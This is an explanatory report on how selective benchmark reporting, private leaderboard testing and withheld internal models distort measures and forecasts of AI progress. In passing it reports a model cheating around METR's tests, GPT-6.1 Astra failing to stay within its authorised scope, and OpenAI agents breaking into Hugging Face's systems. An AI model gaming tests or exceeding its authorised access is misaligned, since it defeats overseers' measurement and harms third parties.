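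A variant can also win more votes on Chatbot Arena without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples with data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a Llama model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so these figures don't show how large the gain would be on the real leaderboard. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that a higher Arena score means equal progress on other tasks.

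Private testing changes the slope of a trend only while the amount of testing changes. Suppose a company goes from testing one variant to testing 27 in a year, and all are equally good and receive 1,000 votes each. Reporting only the best score then adds about 22 points to that year's apparent progress. Testing 27 again the next year adds nothing further, and doubling the number to 54 would add only about 3 points. The distortion of a company's trend is therefore largest when it first adopts the practice, but comparisons between companies that test different numbers of variants are distorted at every date.

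If companies can test dozens of models and hide all the scores but one, outsiders also lose evidence of how reliably those companies build good models. A company that needed 27 attempts to reach a given score may be in a weaker position than one that needed two. Willison complained that Arena had skipped this point in its first response.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied that it had favoured large companies, saying that any developer could test as many private models as capacity allowed. It promised that if more than 10 models had been in testing at the same time, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. The policy that LMArena published in September 2025 applies more broadly, marking the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary. However, it requires "enough fresh votes" without giving a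 number.

Votes cast after release are free of selection bias because the company has already made its choice. But if the operator combines them with the earlier votes, the error shrinks only gradually as new votes accumulate. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after it, about 60% of the error remains, so an excess of 13 points falls to about 8. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the error immediately, though the score would be noisier at first.

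By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also allowed early scores for models that would soon become public, if the developer confirmed in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. This requirement addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time, and to publish every score, but Arena did neither. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating stabilizes.

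### Which tests developers report

Companies also choose which benchmarks to mention when they release a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identifies 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

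The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The chance that two randomly chosen releases both report it is about 0.468², or 22%. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of releases, so a random pair shares it about 6% of the time. For the fifteenth, the chance is under 3%. Two releases are more likely to have at least one benchmark in common, but readers usually can't compare them on a particular benchmark from the announcements alone.

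Different groups of developers report different tests. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was the most often reported benchmark for open-weight models but the fourteenth for closed ones. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. Anyone who compares these groups using published scores must therefore rely on the tests that both report, which may not be typical of either group.

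Some developers choose to report results from tests they wrote themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 10 tests that OpenAI had created and highlighted. They looked only at announcements, not at model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so the full public record may allow more comparisons than these figures suggest. But journalists and customers are most likely to read the announcements.

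Suppose a model takes 10 tests and matches its rivals on average, but does somewhat better on some tests and worse on others. If these deviations follow a normal distribution and the developer publishes only the five most favourable results, the published results will average about 0.74 standard deviations above the model's real average. They will overstate how well the model compares with its rivals, even if every score is accurate.

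### One system, several scores

A model's score on a single benchmark can vary widely with the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages its memory and tools. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

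Both scores are defensible. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with models from other companies, and the foundation treats that score as the like-for-like figure. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well. An analyst who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's higher score would mistake some of the effect of the different harness for progress.

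METR faced a harder choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated by getting around the test instead of doing the task as intended. The longest figure is about 24 times the shortest. At one doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's original data, that gap corresponds to more than two and a half years of progress.

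Scoring a cheating run as a failure gives a shorter time horizon than scoring it as a success. The shorter figure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, but it could underestimate the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Excluding cheating runs makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, because most of the excluded runs would have been failures. The data would then be missing not at random. The horizons from excluding these runs or scoring them as successes also depend heavily on extrapolation, since METR's suite has few tasks of even eight hours with measured human times.

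A score can also be too low because the testers didn't find a good way to use the model, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. They may have written a poor prompt, given the model too little time to think or left out a tool it needed, such as a calculator. Its effect on scores is opposite to that of selecting the best results. Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score, which partly offsets under-elicitation.

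Under-elicitation can make progress look faster than it is if testers get better at drawing out what models can do. Suppose an old model scored 40% when it came out and would score 50% with today's harness, and a new model scores 60% with today's harness. The recorded improvement is 20 points, but only 10 come from the model. Retesting the old model with today's harness would reveal this, if its developer still offers it. Under-elicitation can also make progress look slower than it is, because testers have had years to learn how to use older models and may have had only days with the newest one.

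### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins incomplete tables

No model has a score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted it to 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

For a simple case of how the index bridges such gaps, take two tests whose slopes are both 1.

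| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 27% |
| Model Y | not tested | 73% |

Model X scores 50% on test 1, so its capability equals the difficulty of that test. X scores 27% on test 2, so the difficulty of test 2 is about one unit above X's capability. Model Y scores 73% on test 2, so its capability is about one unit above the difficulty of that test and about two units above X's capability. The formula predicts that Y would score about 88% on test 1, although nobody has run Y on that test.

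This calculation depends on the scores that connect the models. Suppose the developer of X ran test 2 several times and published a lucky 38% instead of the typical 27%. Test 2 would then appear to be only half a unit above X, which would lower the estimate for Y to one and a half units above X. In the real index, each estimate depends on many scores, so one inflated score would distort the estimates less. It would partly raise the model's own estimate and partly lower the test's estimated difficulty.

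Omitted scores cause a different error. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. If Anthropic published only programming scores and Google only image scores, the index would overestimate both companies' models. It has one number for each model's capability, so a model that is good at everything can get the same number as one whose developer reported only its strengths.

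Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. At scores near zero, the curve is almost flat, so the data can't distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one. The first model to do well on such a test could be rated too highly until other models take it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI revised the index to use Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the scores to narrow it. Its result is a range of probable capabilities for each model, which should usually be wider for a model with few scores. This is a better description of what the data can support than a single number, but it doesn't by itself correct for selective reporting. For a model of given capability, the distribution of published scores is

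p(score | published) = p(score) × P(published | score) / P(published).

If the chance of publication doesn't depend on the score, the last two terms cancel, and the published scores are typical of all the scores. If developers are more likely to publish high scores, the terms don't cancel, and the analysis has to include an estimate of how strongly publication depends on the score, which the published scores alone can't provide. Without that estimate, the index can give a narrow range around the wrong value.

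Tests that Epoch AI runs itself are more useful than results reported by developers, because the developer can't hide a bad result. Undisclosed overlap between training and test data can still inflate the score.

### Results that researchers never publish

Academic papers can have the same problem as company announcements. Papers rarely report failed experiments, as Barnett warned, so published methods look more successful than all the methods people tried. Researchers can also choose which run of an experiment to report. Training usually starts from random values, and a different random seed can give a different result. Someone who runs five seeds and reports the best will overstate the typical result by 1.16 standard deviations, as in the table above.

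Readers could allow for this if papers reported how much their results varied, but most don't. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that send each piece of work to a suitable model or component. Only 25% of the papers with experiments reported how much results varied between random seeds. The review rated 38% of the comparisons it assessed as at high risk of bias. The share was 48% in the fastest-growing category, studies of systems that divide tasks among several AI agents.

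In medicine, researchers often look for missing results by comparing small studies with large ones. Small studies are noisier, so they need a larger apparent effect to look convincing. If journals and authors leave out unconvincing results, the published small studies will show larger effects than the published large ones. The comparison requires a measure of precision for every study, but three quarters of the papers that Mai and colleagues reviewed lacked the most obvious one.

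Another approach is to compare papers that were selected in different ways. Mai and colleagues included preprints partly because journals may prefer positive results, and their main conclusions held when they used only peer-reviewed work. This suggests that peer review didn't add much bias to those conclusions. But authors also choose whether to post a preprint, so neither group includes experiments that nobody wrote up.

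*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) compiled 2,507 comparisons between AI and other methods of scientific analysis, such as traditional statistics and physical simulation. AI performed better in about two thirds of them. It was both worse and more expensive in 19.3%, so unfavourable results do get published, but we can't tell from this how many are missing. Suppose AI performed better in half of all comparisons ever made, and researchers published every success but only half of the failures. AI would then perform better in two thirds of the published comparisons, about the same share as in the paper.

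Their sample also includes only papers that reported both performance and compute use. If researchers are more likely to report compute use when their AI method needs little compute, the sample will understate how much compute AI needs. One can't check this directly, because the other papers don't report compute use, but one can check whether AI performs as well in those papers as in the sample.

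Suppose such a test had 1,100 comparisons, half from each group, and AI won about two thirds of the comparisons in both. The difference between the groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A p-value of 0.8 would mean chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 80% of the time, not that there was an 80% chance of no bias. This result would be good evidence against a difference of 15 points but poor evidence against one of 3. If many of the comparisons came from the same papers, the margin of error would be wider.

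Such a result would also provide little evidence about whether researchers' decisions to report cost depend on the cost itself, since the test compares performance. And it couldn't rule out unpublished failures. If half of the failures in each group went unpublished, AI's record would be inflated equally in both, and the test would show no difference.

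## How far ahead of the public record are unreleased systems?

AI companies test and use their models before they release them, so the most capable system in existence is usually one the public can't use yet. Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how far ahead it is. The best evidence comes from individual systems whose history became known later, or whose developers discussed them before release.

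### Seven systems and their dates

Four dates matter for each system: when its training finished, when the company's staff first used it, when the company first published results from it, and when the public could first use it. In the table, "by" means the system existed on that date and may be older. A dash means the date is unknown.

| System | Training finished | First internal use | First results published | Public release |
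|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | – | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| o1 | – | by November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | – | by July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | none, selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | by 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | by 28 September 2026 | – | shelved |
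| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | – | by 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | none by 31 October 2026 |

Some of these dates come from the developers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report on the model, states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The release date is from *GPT-4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, states that staff could use an early version from 24 February. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's release date. Willison (2026) reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* that only a limited set of organisations got the model that day, and that paying ChatGPT users had to wait a few days longer.

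The evidence for other dates is second-hand. The early date for o1 comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, in which Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, identifies o1 with a project called Q* that existed by November 2023. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, dates the first results from Astra to 1 August. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* dates OpenAI's release of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, to 8 September. The model that produced the solution was still unreleased on 31 October, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026).

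The history of GPT-6.1 Astra also rests on press reports. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's own list of releases fits this account, with two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, between late September and early November, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

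These dates are enough to calculate five lags.

| System | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training finished | public release | about 7 months |
| o1 | known to exist | public release | about 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | first internal use | first results | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | first results | public release | 33 days |
| Mathematics model | first results | still unreleased on 31 October | at least 53 days |

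The much shorter lags in 2026 aren't directly comparable with those in 2022–24 because they start from different events. No system in the table has all four dates. GPT-4's seven-month lag starts at the end of training, and OpenAI spent that time testing and changing the model, so the August 2022 version differed from the one it released. Astra's 33-day lag starts when OpenAI first published results from it. If OpenAI had already been using Astra for six months by then, its total lag would be similar to GPT-4's.

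OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place an estimated two and a half to seven weeks after the planned date. The range is wide because the exact day planned in October isn't known. It measures how long the public waited for a model of equal capability only if GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, which outsiders can't check.

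### Systems that can't enter the table

These seven cases are themselves a selected sample, because a system enters the table only if its developer, a journalist or an insider reveals that it exists. If a company trained a model, used it for a year and replaced it without telling anyone, it would be missing from the table. We therefore can't use the average lag in the table to estimate the average for all systems.

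The selection is stronger for recent systems. Suppose companies release half of their models two months after finishing them and the other half after ten months, and never mention a model before its release. Someone studying models from several years ago will find an average lag of six months. Among models finished in the past half-year, they will find only those with a two-month lag, because the others are still secret. They would wrongly conclude that lags had fallen by two thirds.

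Developers also have reasons to talk about some systems early. A model that wins a gold medal or solves a famous problem is good publicity, but one that is only somewhat better than the last isn't worth announcing before it is for sale. The unreleased systems that outsiders hear about may therefore be unusually impressive and disclosed unusually early.

### Knowing about a model without being able to use it

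The public sometimes learns what a system can do before it gets access to it. The clearest example is Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and released the model to the public 27 days later.

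OpenAI has repeatedly published mathematics from models it hadn't released. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 20 February, presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI posted in August, described that model as unreleased and also included ten results from Astra. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics.

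The olympiad model of 2025 followed the same pattern. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei announcing, in the month of the contest, that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same rules as human contestants. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team had started work on the problem only a few months before, so OpenAI can't have hidden this ability for long.

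Wei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't expect to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, so an analyst who judged the company by its newest product would have underestimated the capability it had announced three weeks earlier. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, later said that the model was still in development and that public releases required a lot of polish, so secrecy doesn't explain all of the delay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. OpenAI planned to release an improved version, so the model that won the medal may never have become a product.

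Published results are still a poor substitute for access because the company chooses them. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI disclosed more in October. It had given the unnamed model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The ratio of families to problems, 9%, isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough and one family can contain several papers.

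Outsiders also can't repeat the work, because OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for the October results or name the model. It told journalists that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A proof is easier to check than most claims about AI, because its correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it. But forecasters also need to know how much help the model had and how often it fails, which a correct proof doesn't show.

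Labs sometimes announce a result without releasing the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders knew about the claim but couldn't check it. Early announcements can also be wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist first said that the internal model had probably solved six of the ten First Proof problems, then lowered the count to five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

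Whether an access lag delays a publication-based measure depends on what the measure requires. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores on many standard benchmarks, so an analyst could add the model to a benchmark trend on 7 April even though the public couldn't use it. A capability index is built from benchmark scores, so mathematical manuscripts don't help to place a model on it. METR has to run a model itself to measure its time horizon, so it needs access from the developer. The same system can therefore have a different lag in each measure.

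An analyst also has to decide whether a trend should cover only models that the public can use or all models with published results. The best models in these two groups can differ for months. Anthropic published scores for Mythos Preview without making it generally available. It later released Claude Opus 4.8, its best public model at the time, and concluded that it did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities.

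### The Redwood estimate of 2.5 months

Buck tried to estimate how much people inside AI companies know that outsiders don't. He compared learning the private information that usually comes with a job at a frontier AI company to having a crystal ball that gives him all the information he would otherwise have in n months. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to someone who wants AI to go well if n were 2.5 months.

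This is the judgement of one researcher, Buck, who reached it by thinking about what insiders know in three areas, not by calculating it from data. The median answer among company staff he had asked was similar, but he notes that nobody has done a proper survey, and he isn't very sure of his conclusion.

The estimate also doesn't measure how far ahead unreleased models are. Buck thinks the most valuable private information concerns safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and what problems they run into. He thinks early knowledge of capabilities matters less, because companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He ranks private knowledge of algorithms last because he doubts that companies have many secrets that matter for safety. Someone who cares only about capabilities might therefore choose a number below 2.5 months.

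There are also reasons to choose a larger figure. Buck hears rumours and often talks to people who work at AI companies, and his crystal ball would show him future rumours as well as future publications. Someone who relies on papers and benchmark scores starts with less information and would gain more from working at one of these companies. An employee also learns mainly about one company, and not everything about it. Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive. The combined secrets of all the companies must be worth more than what one employee learns.

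Buck's historical examples include ideas as well as models. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Knowing about either would have improved an outsider's forecast, but a table of release dates wouldn't show them.

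But insiders don't always see what is coming. Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and that DeepSeek-V3 was better than most people expected, including employees of American companies. This supports his view that working at one company doesn't give someone very many months of foresight.

Buck's estimate is most useful as a rough check on claims that insiders are far ahead of the public. Using his 2.5 months as the lag in a trend of capability scores would be a mistake, because most of the value he counts comes from other kinds of knowledge.

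### The argument that the gap is large and growing

Delaney and Acharya (2025), both AI policy researchers, are more worried. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, they argue that companies increasingly hold unreleased systems considerably ahead of anything the public can use. They say that each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside its company before release. They think the gap could widen and that companies may never release some important systems.

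Delaney and Acharya's main argument is that the better AI becomes at research, the more a company gains by keeping its best system to itself. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers helps its owner build the next model, and selling access to it gives competitors the same help. They point out that Google already used AI to write over a quarter of its new code and had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that only its staff could use.

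The argument is plausible, but the essay contains little evidence that the gap had grown by August 2025. Delaney and Acharya don't compare lags over time. Their main example of a system ahead of the public is the olympiad model, whose result OpenAI had announced the month before. Google's assistant shows that companies build tools for themselves, but a model trained on Google's code isn't necessarily more capable in general than the one Google sells.

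Delaney and Acharya disagree with Buck partly because they are asking a different question. They worry that spies could steal an internal model, saboteurs could corrupt it, or it could misbehave inside the company's own systems. These dangers exist from the first day of internal use, even if the company has published every score. Buck asks what an outsider would learn from a job at an AI company, and an announced result closes much of that gap.

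They also agree about an important part of the future. Buck expects the information gap to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release models faster. But he thinks that if one company gets clearly ahead because its AI speeds up its research, it will face less pressure to release anything, and the gap could become much larger. They mainly disagree about whether competition or the value of keeping a model private currently has the stronger effect.

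### What the events of 2026 show about each force

Competition was intense. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A company in this position seems very unlikely to leave a finished flagship unused for most of a year.

Frequent releases don't prove that lags are short. A company that finishes a model every two months and holds each one for six months still releases one every two months. Each release can also be only a small improvement on the last. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on one test of agents, but outsiders can't tell whether it was close to the best model the company had. Showing that competition shortens the lag would require knowing when staff first used each model, which companies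 rarely disclose.

The unnamed mathematics model is a test of Buck's view that OpenAI is no longer in a position to hold back a leading model for seven months. By the end of October, less than two months had passed since the model's first results. Counting from those results, it would have to stay unreleased until April 2027 to reach seven months. Outsiders may have trouble recognising the model when it comes out, since OpenAI hadn't named it. GPT-6.2 Astra could be a descendant of it or an unrelated system.

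Safety concerns delayed some releases in 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In another post, OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

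Delaying a release and pausing training affect the gap in capability differently. If a company withholds a finished model for a month but continues its research, the internal frontier advances and the gap widens. If it stops training for a month, the internal frontier doesn't advance, so the gap stays the same, or shrinks if the company releases a finished model in the meantime. OpenAI did some of both in August, so one can't simply add its two-week pause to the lag.

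Safety checks can shorten insiders' lead over the public if staff also have to wait. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, and a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents. Anthropic had introduced a similar step for Mythos Preview in February, but its review took only 24 hours, which barely changes a six-week lag between internal use and the first published results.

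Mythos Preview is the clearest example of the effect of restricted access. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Zvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from public use entirely. This fits Delaney and Acharya's prediction that important systems might remain private, but Anthropic's stated reason was the danger of misuse, not the advantage of having the model to itself. Anthropic also published a long report on what the model could do.

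By November, Anthropic was restricting particular abilities instead of a whole model. TecAdmin describes Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Only verified organisations and some business customers can use Mythos. Anthropic released both on 9 November, so the public did not have to wait longer to use the model for ordinary tasks. But ordinary customers' tests of Fable in cybersecurity and biology will partly measure its safeguards.

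OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it obtained its published cyber results with special access that most customers don't have. An independent tester with an ordinary account could get a much lower score because the model refuses the task. As more abilities are restricted this way, a single figure for the public's lag behind the frontier becomes less meaningful, because the public may be level with insiders in programming but months behind in cybersecurity.

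The use of AI in AI research could matter most, but the evidence about it from 2026 is limited. OpenAI said Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This shows that internal models are becoming useful for research, but OpenAI still put Astra on sale. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend. It concluded that other factors were responsible and that AI had not accelerated its research enough to explain the gains, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

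So far, no leading company is known to have stopped selling its best models in order to keep a research advantage. A company that did this would have no reason to announce it. The public releases of 2026 show that companies still want customers, but a company can sell a strong model while keeping a stronger one for its researchers.

Faster research would also widen the gap even if release policies stayed the same, because a given lag hides twice as much progress when the frontier moves twice as fast. Each month of lag may already hide more progress than it used to. Before April 2024, when the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 8 points a year, GPT-4's seven-month lag corresponded to a little under 5 points. At 15 points a year, a lag of less than four months hides as much. If AI doubles the speed of research again, companies would have to halve their lags to keep the public as close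 to the frontier as it is now.

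## How can a forecast be corrected for systems nobody outside can see?

A forecast of advanced AI can be about when a company gets a system to work or when the public learns of it. If a company finishes a system and keeps it secret, the first kind of forecast has already come true but the second is still open.

### Two dates from one belief

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, dates AI milestones by when they become public. In an early version of one such question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the answer is the date of the first talk, press release, paper or other public report that describes the system and its capabilities. If a company describes a system in March and the judges decide in October that it qualified, the answer is March. A credible statement by the developers is enough, so nobody outside the company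 needs access to the system.

Later versions use the words "publicly announced". *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) asked about a fairly modest form of general AI. In October 2025, forecasters' estimates were October 2027 for that question and June 2033 for a more demanding version. By July 2026, the estimates had moved to August 2028 and October 2032, respectively. On the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies the more demanding question and its rules, so its price is also a forecast of an announcement.

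The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when events will happen inside companies. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose internal models are more advanced than its public ones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, estimates when the leading company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

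A forecaster can consistently give very different probabilities that an AI system will exist by a certain date and that the public will know about it by then. Suppose the forecaster thinks a company is equally likely to finish a system in any month of 2028 or 2029, and will announce it six months later. There is then a 50% chance that the system exists by the end of 2028, but only a 25% chance that the public knows about it by then, because the company would have to finish it in the first half of the year.

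Creation and announcement dates are also easy to mix up. Metaculus has another question about how many months will pass between the creation of a weakly general AI and that of the first superintelligent one. In October 2025 the estimate was 32.8 months. Adding this to the October 2027 estimate gives July 2030, but October 2027 is the estimated date of an announcement, and the interval, judging by the question's title, begins at creation. If the announcement comes three months after creation, the result should be April 2030.

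The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has tied its questions more closely to public knowledge. A question in one of its tournaments asked when a system would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". Its 2026 survey asked about the date by which most members of its expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. That date depends on what the panel knows, because its members can't agree about a system they have never heard of. They may also argue for months about a known system, which would make the date later still.

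The difference between two published forecasts therefore isn't an estimate of the disclosure lag, because the forecasts use different definitions of the systems and different conditions. The AI Futures Project explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, whereas Metaculus forecasters have to allow for slowdowns.

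### Shifting the curve by an assumed lag

The simplest correction is to extend the public trend until it reaches the milestone and then subtract the lag between internal and public models. If public models will reach the milestone at time T, and the lag at that time is L, a company reaches it internally at T − L.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a public model, which was 15 minutes, and extended the trend to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. They then subtracted the gap between internal and public systems from the forecast date, using a median of 1.2 months and an 80% interval from 0.25 to 6 months. If the public trend reaches that level on 1 July 2028, an internal system would reach it in late May with the median gap, or at the start of January with a six-month gap.

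The distribution they chose is skewed, so the average gap is about 2.6 months, more than twice the median. Under that distribution, there is about an 8% chance of a gap of seven months or more, like the one before GPT-4's release. The gap can also be converted into a difference in capability. Lifland and Jurkovic's median doubling time for horizons was 4.5 months, so a gap of 1.2 months means the best internal model had a horizon of about 18 minutes when the best public one had a horizon of 15. With a gap of six months, the internal model's horizon would have been about 38 minutes.

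The correction assumes that the forecaster knows how long the lag will be when the milestone arrives. Past releases are a weak guide, since a company with a superhuman coder would have an unusually strong reason to keep it for its own research. If the company never released the system, no finite lag would be right.

Opinions differ on how well the secrecy predicted in *AI 2027* has held up. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog had expected from the scenario that a company would keep a model like OpenBrain's Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, but thought the real gap had become very small. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original forecast, matched the scenario's "Model kept internal" to Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. But the scenario also restricts knowledge of the model to a small group, whereas Anthropic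 published a long report on Mythos Preview, which makes a big difference to a forecaster who needs to know what frontier models can do.

When the lag between internal and public models shrinks, the public frontier rises faster than the internal one. The formula for a changing lag shows that a corrected trend would therefore have less acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic originally argued that the lag seemed to have shrunk, from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to about one month for xAI's Grok 3, and that allowing for this would make progress look more like accelerating growth. They withdrew the argument as mistaken in December 2025.

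Forecasters can also correct twice for the same gap. The AI Futures Project now relies most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Some of the project's evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The staff may have been using unreleased models. If so, their answers already reflect the internal frontier, and subtracting a release lag from a forecast based on them would make the date too early.

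Such data bring a new problem, because outsiders can't check the answers. The project's simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and estimated that AI could replace a company's human programmers when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from the survey's figure of 4 would shorten this to 13 months. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still right.

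METR's measurements of uplift were much lower, between 1.04 and 1.2. But METR thought these were underestimates because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study of it, which is another case of selection bias. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. A forecast that starts from 1.04 and keeps the same doubling time gives a wait of 44 months. The choice of starting uplift therefore affects the forecast far more than a lag of 1.2 months does.

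### Correcting for reporting delay

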